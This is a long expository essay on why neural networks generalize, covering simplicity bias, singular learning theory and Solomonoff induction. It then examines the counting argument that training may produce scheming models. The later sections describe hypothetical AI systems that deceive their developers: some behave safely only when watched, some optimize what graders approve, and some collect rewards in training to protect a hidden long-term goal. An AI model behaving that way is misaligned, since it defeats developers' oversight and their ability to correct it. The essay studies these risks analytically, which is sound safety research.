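Suppose the degree is 150 and the polynomial must pass exactly through a single training point, $x=1$ and $y=1$. With $\gamma=10$, the smallest penalty comes from the coefficients 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. The curve is nearly flat, and at $x=1.1$ it predicts 1.01. With $\gamma=1$, which penalizes all powers equally, every coefficient is $1/151$ and the prediction at 1.1 is about 118,000. Both settings use the same class of polynomials, so its capacity can't explain the difference.

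Wilson found that a degree-150 polynomial with a growing penalty described both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, and could also fit pure noise perfectly. On three regression problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, whatever the size of the training set.

He also reproduced double descent in a linear model whose features are copies of the target with independent noise added to each. One such feature is a poor predictor, but the noise cancels when the model averages many of them. He measured the model's effective dimensionality, $\sum_i h_i/(h_i+\alpha)$, where the $h_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and $\alpha$ is a constant. This counts the directions in which the data determine the weights. With $\alpha=1$, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count as 0.99, 0.5 and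 0.01, or 1.5 in total. As he added features, the effective dimensionality rose until the model could fit the data perfectly, then fell.

A soft preference can replace a rule built into the architecture. Many properties of a molecule stay the same when it rotates. Wilson reports that a soft preference for this symmetry worked as well as enforcing it exactly, and that soft preferences did significantly better when the data was only approximately symmetric.

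These examples show that a flexible model with a suitable preference can behave like deep networks. But Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty himself, and nobody writes such a preference into an ordinary network.

### What randomly drawn networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the preference in untrained networks. They used a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The network's function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. They drew the weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

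Some functions appeared many times in the 10 billion draws, which would almost certainly have contained no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The $r$-th most common function had a frequency close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common one accounted for about 1% of the draws. If the pattern continues down to the rarest functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws are enough to confirm only about the first ten. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression that is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns.

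A result from algorithmic information theory suggests why. For a broad range of procedures that turn random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output is at most $2^{-aK+b}$, where $K$ approximates the length of its shortest description and $a$ and $b$ are constants. As Valle Pérez and colleagues note, this bound shows what form a procedure's bias takes if it has one, but doesn't prove that the procedure is biased.

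The original experiment could not establish that the bias caused good generalization, because the team had no way to change the bias much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied the same seven-input functions with ten-layer networks of tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. Increasing the standard deviation of these networks' random starting weights from 1 to 8 weakens their preference for simple functions.

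Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted them all, and was then tested on the other 64. $2^{64}$ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with a stronger bias toward simple functions generalized much better than those with a weaker bias when the true function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

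Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This was still not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

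Mingard and colleagues also tested capacity reasoning directly by limiting the complexity of the functions each learner could choose and gradually raising the limit. The unbiased learner's error rose in proportion to the limit, as the classical bound for finite classes predicts. The error of the strongly biased networks hardly changed once the limit had passed the complexity of the true function, so classical theory was a poor guide to their behavior.

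The preference also causes errors. The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the true one. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. If it is ten bits simpler than the true function, a $2^{-K}$ preference makes it 1,024 times as likely before any examples are seen, so after 64 examples the two are about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues combined the preference and the chance of fitting the data in much this way, and predicted quite accurately how complex the functions found by SGD would be.

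The evidence from larger networks is more limited. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, raising the spread of the starting weights again worsened generalization, and on MNIST it also made randomly drawn networks compute more complex functions. But the team couldn't calculate the full prediction for networks of this size. The spread of the weights also affects how signals and gradients pass through a deep network, so simplicity may not be the only thing that changed. The team wanted to explain why networks generalize at all, and they allow that the optimizer may add its own biases.

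### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a mathematical reason for a network to favour some solutions over others. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over weight settings and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. The free energy $F$ of a region of weight settings is low when the region ends up with a lot of probability. For the region around a solution with average loss $L$ on $n$ examples, the classical approximation is

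$$F\approx nL+\frac d2\ln n,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. This formula assumes that every small change in the parameters changes what the model computes. Neural networks violate the assumption, since many different weight settings compute the same function. Watanabe's formula replaces $d/2$ with a number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller:

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n.$$

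The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as we demand a better fit, meaning a smaller $\varepsilon$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$.

One example is a model that multiplies its input by a slope of $ab^2$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ each lie between −1 and 1. The slope is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings that produce a zero slope form a cross. The settings that produce a slope of 0.5 form two short curves. About 19% of weight settings produce a slope within 0.01 of zero, but only 0.41% produce one within 0.01 of 0.5, so slopes near zero are 46 times as common. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the shares fall to 2% and 0.0041%, and slopes near zero are 480 times as common.

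The squared loss is proportional to the square of the error in the slope, so the tighter tolerance corresponds to a loss 10,000 times smaller. The region around zero shrank by a factor of about 10, which is $10{,}000^{1/4}$, and the other by a factor of 100, which is $10{,}000^{1/2}$. The learning coefficients are therefore 1/4 and 1/2. The classical formula gives $d/2=1$ for both.

When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ is more probable, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. It can be more probable even when its loss is higher. Suppose one solution has $\lambda=1{,}000$ and another has $\lambda=2{,}000$ but a loss lower by 0.001 per example. The first is more probable until there are about 17 million examples, when the probability shifts abruptly to the second. Physicists call such changes phase transitions, and they are among the theory's most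 distinctive predictions.

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the theory does not explain generalization, partly because its theorems concern Bayesian learners with a great deal of data, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work, which Skalse co-wrote, finding that Bayesian learning and gradient descent give similar results to a first approximation, so this gap may not matter much for average accuracy.

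Skalse's more serious objection was that a low learning coefficient doesn't make a function a sensible guess. He used a polynomial model to show this, but the two-weight model shows it too. If we change the output from $ab^2x$ to $(0.5+ab^2)x$, a slope of 0.5 has the coefficient 1/4 and a slope of zero has 1/2. Watanabe's formula still holds, but it now favours a slope of 0.5 over a slope of zero. Whether the favoured function is right depends on how the model turns weights into functions and on what the world is like. Skalse thought it more promising to study the map from weights to functions directly, as the experiments with random networks do.

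The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, largely agreed. He distinguished how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all from why neural networks generalize on natural data. He thought the theory was close to answering the first question but far from answering the second. It does reduce the second to the question of why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was progress and thought low coefficients probably do go with simplicity in real networks. Murfet saw the theory's main value in explaining phase transitions and the emergence of structure during training.

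In 2025 Murfet and colleagues argued that alignment research needs this kind of theory. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through its training data, so they need to know how patterns in the data produce structure inside the model. This is a good reason to do the research, but developers can't yet use the theory to tell which of two such networks they have.

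### The missing theorem

Even if networks prefer simple functions, an account of generalization must still explain why simple functions predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many accounts of deep learning skip this step, and that the omission is easy to miss because "simple" has two meanings. In classical theory, it describes a class of models, and a theorem links a class's low capacity to a small generalization gap without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer accounts, it describes a single model with a small norm or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single models.

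The classical theorem gives no reason to prefer simple models as such. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a class of yes-or-no classifiers and one additional function, which can be arbitrarily complicated. If we reverse every classifier's output on the inputs where the additional function outputs yes, the classifiers may all become very complicated, but the VC dimension of the class stays the same.

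Wilson would reply that compression bounds are theorems of this kind. They connect a single model's description length to its error, but they would hold equally well for a code that gave its shortest descriptions to bizarre functions. They can't explain why, in the codes people use, some short description fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues also make this point, and conclude that the bounds rely on an assumption about the learning problem.

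They consider several justifications for that assumption. One is that the world is simple, but this is a very strong claim, and supporting it with the success of machine learning would be circular if the aim is to explain that success. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs, but less so for text gathered from the whole internet.

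A third option is to look for the relevant structure one field at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. Wilson is more optimistic about a general preference and cites a result that even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, have a useful bias for tabular data.

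Sterkenburg and colleagues call the third option something of a retreat because it gives up on a general principle, but it is also the easiest option to test. Researchers can measure the statistics of photographs and change them to see whether networks do worse. They can't test the claim that the world is simple in this way.

### Why data alone cannot choose

Collecting more data doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, as the earlier example with the numbers 0 to 18 shows. The obvious rule, $f(x)=x$, and the strange one, $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, both fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11 but give different values at 0.

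If the learner now finds that 0 goes to 0, the strange rule is ruled out, but another one, $x+x(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, still fits. Even after the learner has seen 18 of the 19 inputs, 19 functions still fit, one for each possible answer to the last. A Bayesian who starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore gives every answer a probability of 1/19 at each new input, however many inputs came before. Held-out tests don't help such a learner either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine one that keeps drawing random functions that fit the data until one also passes a test on held-out inputs. With two held-out inputs, this takes about 361 attempts, and the function that passes is still no better than chance on the rest.

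Past experience also cannot justify a preference without some prior assumption. Suppose the learner has solved a hundred such problems and the answer was $f(x)=x$ every time. The rule that assigns a function to each problem is itself an unknown function, so the same counting applies. The next answer could be any of the $19^{19}$ functions, because each is consistent with the first hundred answers.

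Ebtekar and colleagues give an evolutionary version, with an infinite population of creatures that are each born with a fixed function and die on any day they give the wrong answer. After three days all the survivors agree on 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 lives through the fourth day. Evolution can improve the odds only if some functions were more common at the start. In nature they probably were, since simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones.

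The rule $f(x)=x$ looks simpler in the usual notation, but not in every notation. Suppose we record each output as $z=y-(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ instead of $y$. The three observations stay the same, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. But the strange rule, $y=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, becomes $z=x$, and $y=x$ becomes a cubic. People have good reason to find the second notation unnatural, but that reason doesn't come from the three observations.

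### Solomonoff induction and available information

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learning method that prefers simple patterns but excludes no computable one. It treats every possible computer program as a predictor and gives a program of $k$ bits a weight proportional to $2^{-k}$. It predicts with the weighted average of all the programs, and those that predict badly lose influence. In an ordinary programming language, the strange rule takes about 13 more bits than the obvious one, because its program has to contain the numbers 4, 8 and 11. Solomonoff induction would therefore start by giving the obvious rule nearly 7,000 times the weight of the strange one.

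Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed bound on its total log loss, where the log loss of a prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$ if the predictor gave probability $p$ to what actually happened. If some 100-bit program predicts a sequence well, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on that sequence is at most about 100 bits higher than the program's, however long the sequence is. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but the method can serve as an ideal for comparison.

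Program length depends on the programming language, so a preference for short programs still depends on notation. A language built around $z$ would reverse which functions count as more probable. Switching between general-purpose languages changes program lengths by at most the size of a translation program, but on a small data set that difference can determine which function is preferred.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to the information the learner already has. They give every program access to a store $q$, which could be a snapshot of the World Wide Web, including all the programming languages in use. A program can then be short because it points to something in the store. For example, a short command can download the full text of *Hamlet*, even though the text is long. They call information accessible if a short program with access to $q$ can retrieve or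 compute it.

Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff induction with access to this store, and let $p$ be the code of a rival predictor. They prove that on any sequence $x$ of observations, the total log loss satisfies

$$\mathrm{loss}(M^q)-\mathrm{loss}(p)\le I^q(p:x)+\text{constant},$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that knowing $p$ would save in describing $x$ to someone who already has $q$. A rival with the next thousand random bits copied into its code can win by a thousand bits. A rival with a thousand unrelated random bits in its code gains nothing from them. They also prove that a short program, even one that uses randomness, can't be expected to create much of this information about the data. A much better rival must therefore contain information about the answers that the learner had no way to obtain.

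This gives a reason to prefer the obvious rule for the three observations without calling it simple. A learner could have proposed $f(x)=x$ after the first observation and then predicted the next two correctly. It could not have proposed the strange rule at that point without already knowing 8 and 11.

This is a better answer than an appeal to simplicity in the abstract, but it doesn't explain why the preferred functions should predict well, which is what Sterkenburg and colleagues ask. The theorem shows that no accessible alternative would do much better, and that would be true even if every accessible predictor failed. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure $M^q$ will predict accurately. To explain why image classifiers work, one still has to add that photographs contain patterns an accessible program can find.

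The guarantee also applies only to log loss, which penalizes a wrong prediction less when it was made with less confidence. If the score is the number of mistakes, there are sequences of zeros and ones on which $M^q$ gets every bit wrong, while at least one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural and hope for a more general theorem. For now, the theorem doesn't cover classification accuracy, which most of the experiments on generalization measure.

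No one has established how closely real networks approximate this ideal. Randomly drawn wide networks favour functions that narrower ones can compute, but a narrow network is not the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general. Sterkenburg is more sceptical in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). He argues that any predictor people can run favours one particular kind of simplicity, and that identifying a network's bias "can only be a starting point" for explaining its success.

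### Whether the intended behaviour is the simple one

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the problem of notation to AI safety with an invented word, "saferous". Given a condition that holds throughout training and fails once people use the system, an answer is saferous if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a model on safe answers has therefore also trained it on saferous ones, and the training data can't show which property the model learned.

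A preference for simple functions seems to favor the safe policy over the saferous one, because the definition of "saferous" contains the definition of "safe" and adds a condition. If a model has to build the saferous policy out of the safe one, the saferous policy is longer. But other unwanted policies don't contain the intended one. "Give answers that the graders will approve" might be shorter than "give answers that are safe", especially if the developers' idea of safety has many exceptions that the graders rarely check.

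Which policy has the shorter description depends on what the model can already represent, including what it learned in pretraining. A model that learned from its training text to recognize what graders like can specify that concept in few bits. If this made the policy of doing what graders like ten bits shorter than the intended policy, and no training example distinguished the two, a $2^{-K}$ preference would favour the graders' policy by about 1,000 to 1. If the intended policy were ten bits shorter, the ratio would be reversed. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths inside a large network, so anyone who argues that training will produce the intended behaviour because it is simpler, or a schemer because schemers are simpler, has to justify their choice of representation.

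In Mingard and colleagues' experiments on small networks, those strongly biased toward simplicity often learned a function simpler than the true one when they had only 64 examples. If this carries over to larger systems, a model could miss the exceptions in a complicated policy even when its overall preference for simplicity is helpful.

In principle, comparing a model with the ideal predictor $M^q$ can at least show where to look for a remedy. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If $M^q$ would avoid this mistake given the same information, a better learning algorithm might too. If $M^q$ would also make it, the developers need to supply something more, such as photographs of water birds on land. Similarly, training examples on which the intended policy and the graders' policy differ can rule out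 the graders' policy even if it is simpler.

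## The counting argument for scheming

Nobody can yet measure which of two policies is simpler inside a large network, so some safety researchers have tried to estimate the chance of scheming by counting goals. They argue that many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training for strategic reasons, and only a few would lead it to behave well for any other reason. They conclude that a model that behaves well in training is probably a schemer. Critics reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize.

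### Many goals, one behaviour

In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that wants coins in the current episode gets a high reward, and so does one that wants the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. These goals are all fairly specific, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time. Whichever it wants, it may work out that it should collect coins for now, so that training doesn't change its goal before it can act on it. In this sense there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward models of other kinds.

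Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" is to conclude directly from this that training will probably produce a schemer. He doesn't endorse this step, because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any individual model. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob ate Chinese food last night, since he may like Mexican food better.

He also points out how quickly selection can overcome a large ratio. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred steps would then be enough, and a large training run has far more than that. (The halving needs a cause, though. Schemers and non-schemers behave alike in training, so something else about schemers has to put them at a disadvantage, such as the extra reasoning they must do.)

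Carlsmith does find the hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still get a high reward, so without some strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. When he compares the finished models directly, his best guess is that non-schemers have the advantage, because schemers have to do extra reasoning. He worries more that a model will acquire a long-term goal early in training and then protect it.

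Hubinger had made a related case in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He argued that because an aligned model and a deceptive one can behave identically throughout training, only the inductive bias of training can determine which one results. His example was a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Colour and shape predict the labels equally well, but swapping the colours shows that the classifier learned colour. He then compared kinds of model by how many bits it takes to specify them, and as a first pass he counted the models of each kind. Only one set of values exactly matches the developers' own, whereas a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal.

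### The same argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) parodies the counting argument for scheming with an argument of the same structure. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do anything on inputs it hasn't seen. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so by the same reasoning training should produce one that overfits.

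They quantify this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ functions from pairs to sums. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these get every training example right. If we drew one of them at random, the chance that it got more than half of the remaining sums right would be roughly 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$, yet real networks do generalize on this task.

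The random-label experiments suggest that networks can represent the bad functions, so it is hard to save the count by claiming that they can't. Belrose and Pope cite more direct evidence from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers with an added reward for getting held-out examples wrong. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a two-way test, where chance is 50%. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy, even though many of the networks that failed the test had weights close to that network's.

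Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in a memo after reading a draft of the essay. He thought both arguments rest on counting the wrong things. To make a usable version, someone would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions because very many weight settings can produce the same function. Turner had himself written two papers that used counting arguments to explain why decision-makers tend to seek power. He limited his conclusion to models that developers pretrain and then lightly fine-tune on human feedback. He was still worried about systems that people deliberately build as agents and set to work on large projects.

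### When it is safe to assume equal chances

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

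*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is chosen.

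*The Principles of Probability* (2025) avoids some of these problems by stating the principle as a symmetry condition: if swapping two possibilities leaves everything we know unchanged, they must have the same probability. The rules of probability theory don't require this condition, but it is a natural one to want. Swapping the faces of an unmarked die leaves what we know unchanged, but swapping a function that adds numbers correctly with one that gives arbitrary answers does not, because we know that they differ in how many weight settings produce them and how many bits describe them. The condition therefore doesn't support counting functions equally, or counting schemers and non-schemers equally, since schemers and non-schemers differ in the same respects.

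Belrose and Pope consider an objection to the parallel with overfitting. The philosopher Michael Huemer would allow indifference only over whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, we could be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over functions. They reply that a goal is just a compact description of behaviour, and that a component inside a network which looks like an objective may not govern what the whole system does. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it generated more plans, it would find ones that happen to fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, but it wouldn't start plotting to prevent lawsuits.

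That warning is fair for one design, but it doesn't cover all of them. As Carlsmith answered, people do buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans the same way would have goals in a fairly robust sense. The argument about goals also matters less than it might seem, because even if goals are fundamental, nothing in training suggests that it draws them with equal probability.

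### What the defenders answered

Carlsmith accepted that hazy counting would once have led people to give substantial weight to overfitting, and he didn't think that would have been unreasonable. He extended the story about Bob by supposing that the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that Bob spent his free afternoon playing golf. We would have guessed a cinema, but that mistake is little evidence about where he went for dinner. Somebody who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should still think a Chinese restaurant quite likely.

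Carlsmith argued that to infer a low chance of scheming from good generalization, we would have to name a property that makes training favour networks that generalize, then show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, so we would need to ask whether schemers are simple. Behaving the same way on training data and new data won't work as the property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

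This seems right to me only if "nothing about Bob's tastes" is an accurate description of what we know, and by now it isn't quite. -->

The experiments on random networks and on gradient descent do give some evidence about what training favours, and Belrose and Pope offer two considerations of this kind. First, training tends to produce functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle sign that it could get away with something. Second, deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to implement, though a model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited by depth in this way. Both points are worth pursuing, but they only weakly support the essay's conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.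 Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but an estimate that low needs positive evidence against scheming.

Hubinger had a different complaint: he had never meant to count functions, which he agreed is always unsound. He said the count should be over algorithms, and illustrated the difference with an exercise in which some data points lie on a line. Many programs compute that line, because any program that does can be padded with comments and other useless code. He said it is therefore a mistake to assume that there is only one way to learn the line, and to conclude that memorizing the points should win because there are many ways to do that.

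Another participant in the discussion supposed that a network amounts to a one-megabyte program, or 8 million bits. If it stores its training data in a table that takes up half of this, 4 million bits are left to vary freely, which gives $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ versions. A simple algorithm of one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, which gives $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ versions. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalize, and is equivalent to weighting each algorithm by $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is its length in bits.

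We can apply the same count to scheming. Suppose there are $M$ schemer goals of $k$ bits each, the intended goal takes $k_0$ bits, and a schemer needs $e$ extra bits of machinery for deciding when to play along. The ratio of schemers to models with the intended goal is then

$$M\,2^{\,k_0-k-e}.$$

With about a million goals ($M=2^{20}$), $k=30$, $k_0=20$ and $e=15$, the intended goal outweighs the schemers by 32 to 1. If the extra machinery adds no length ($e=0$), the schemers outweigh the intended goal by about 1,000 to 1. The number of goals matters in this version, but no more than the three lengths do, and nobody has measured any of them in a real network.

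Hubinger conceded that researchers don't understand the space of network weights well enough to count in it effectively. Turner took this to mean that nobody had offered a valid counting argument, since an argument about idealized computer programs had even less to do with neural networks than one about functions. Belrose argued that saying there are "lots of ways" to do something means that the networks that do it have a high total measure, which people can investigate empirically.

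Another objection to the parody is that overfitting became rare only after engineers had worked hard to avoid it. Early attempts at training often failed, and researchers kept the methods that worked. Somebody who predicted overfitting before that work would often have been right, and scheming may be at that earlier stage now. The evidence partly supports this objection. Zhang and colleagues' networks generalized without explicit regularizers, but their architectures and training settings already came from a long process of selection, and Peleg and Hein made SGD do much worse just by starting from larger weights. Scheming is also the harder problem, because engineers could use the error on held-out data to find and drop methods that overfit, but a competent schemer does well on held-out data too.

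### Three ways to count the same solutions

A small example shows what the success of deep learning rules out and what it leaves open. Suppose a model faces twelve situations and acts safely or unsafely in each. Somebody is watching in eight of them but not in the other four. The developers train the model to act safely in four of the watched situations and test it on the other four watched ones.

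Training doesn't determine behavior in eight situations, so $2^8=256$ functions fit the data. Only 16 of these pass the held-out test. One of the 16 is safe everywhere, one is safe only when somebody is watching, and the other 14 are safe in only some of the unwatched situations.

To measure volume, we need a network. Let the model act unsafely in situation $i$ when

$$a+bu_i+c_i>0,$$

where $u_i$ is 0 if somebody is watching and 1 if not. We draw $a$ and $b$ at random between −1 and 1 and each $c_i$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and keep the draws that fit the training data. This network can compute all 4,096 functions of the twelve situations, because the $c_i$ decide everything when $a$ and $b$ are close to zero. A slightly different network can compute the same functions. It codes watched situations as 1 and unwatched ones as −1, and it limits $a$ to between −0.5 and 0.5, so the code for watching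 has more influence.

For code length, suppose "safe everywhere" takes 4 bits, "safe when watched" takes 7 bits, and any function can be written out as a list in 16 bits. A description of $k$ bits gets the weight $2^{-k}$. A different language might have a short word for "safe when watched" and need 7 bits for "safe everywhere". The table gives the resulting probabilities in percent.

| How we count | Fails the held-out test | Safe everywhere | Safe only when watched | Other |
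|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each function equally | 93.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Volume, watching coded 0 and 1 | 1.9 | 72.5 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Volume, watching coded 1 and −1 | 1.9 | 19.8 | 72.4 | 5.9 |
| Code length, "safe everywhere" shorter | 4.9 | 84.2 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| Code length, "safe when watched" shorter | 4.9 | 10.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 |

Passing the held-out test would be strong evidence against counting functions equally, which gave a trained model only about a 6% chance of passing. Each further watched situation in the test would roughly halve that chance and barely change the others. But passing wouldn't distinguish between the two networks, or between the two languages, because both members of each pair give that result the same probability. Similarly, the failure of capacity theory refutes uniform counting over functions, and with it the version of the strict argument that relies on such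 counting, but it doesn't settle whether the actual bias of training favours the model that is safe everywhere.

Pakman and colleagues make a related point about the claim that good solutions take up most of the volume. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on what people test it on, not only on the network and its training data. They think a bias towards simple functions is more basic, and that the large volume is a consequence of this bias.

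We also can't tell whether that bias makes scheming more or less likely by calling it simplicity, because what counts as simple depends on the language. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", in which a hypothesis counts as simple just because it is probable, and prefers to measure simplicity by how many parameters a network needs for an algorithm. He adds that a bias towards simplicity may help networks predict because the world has simple patterns, but that there are no true goals for a model to discover in the same way.

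*You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives a reason to fear that the bias favours unintended behaviour. A heuristic that satisfies the developers on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters than human values do, so training might select it even if only the intended behaviour fits all the data. This concern doesn't rely on counting, and it applies to many kinds of misalignment besides scheming.

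### Whether safe policies have zero volume

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe policies are so rare that training can't find them. There are $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of $m$ binary inputs. If a system can compute all of them and only one is safe, the safe share is one in 65,536 for four inputs and about one in $3\times10^{38}$ for seven.

This count fails for addition, where only one function is correct. It also fails before any training, since Valle Pérez and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks strongly favoured simple functions. Yao's example of a unique safe function always outputs zero, which is as simple as a function can be. A realistic safe policy would be much more complicated and might well be rare in the space of weights, but we can't learn how rare from the number of functions.

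Yao also claims that in a ReLU network the robustly safe weight settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. In the proof sketch, Yao says that a small change in the weights can always turn a safe policy into an unsafe one. That is true on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings but not inside the safe region. For example, if a network computes $w\max(x,0)+b$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs above zero are unsafe, then the network is safe whenever $b$ and $w+b$ are both negative. If we draw $w$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and $b$ uniformly between −2 and 2, this happens 44% of the time, and small changes to nearly all of these settings leave them safe.

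Even if the safe set did have no volume, gradient descent could still reach it. Yao argues that a typical path through a high-dimensional space will miss a sufficiently thin set. Training doesn't follow a typical path, though, because every step moves towards lower loss. The weights that exactly fit a linear regression also have zero volume, and gradient descent converges to them from any starting point. Whether training reaches the safe set depends on whether the loss leads there, which can't be determined from the set's volume.

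Yao drew 50,000 linear policies at random, without any training, and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Narrowing the set of policies to a share that small takes about eight halvings, or eight steps at the rate in Carlsmith's illustration. Yao also argues that policies are difficult to verify and that examples of rare disasters are difficult to collect. Those arguments don't depend on the share of policies that are safe.

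### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The dispute revived after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, which argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges reads the book's case as essentially a counting argument and compares it to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, and working proteins tend to resemble each other. Developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced, so the number of possible minds is weak evidence about which minds they are likely to build.

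Gyges quotes the claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", and thinks such language only makes sense as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces. The quote does read that way, and Yudkowsky's earlier writing about the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ minds that a million bits could specify supports this interpretation. But someone could hold the same view because they think training rewards good behaviour regardless of why the model behaves well, and refuting the counting argument wouldn't refute that reason.

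The book's online supplement says an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained for because there are many ways to perform well in training. In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader objected that this reasoning would apply to everything people successfully do with deep learning. The reader's example was a game-playing AI that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. An astronomical number of strange policies still fitted the new data, but training didn't pick one of them.

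Another participant replied that a schemer is a different case. Moving the coin helps because always running right then works less well than collecting the coin. But a model that understands it is in training and wants to get through it will collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so no training example of this sort can count against its goal. The participant granted that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if that kind of scheming were ruled out for other reasons. The disagreement then depends on whether a model becomes able to scheme before training has given it goals that make scheming unnecessary.

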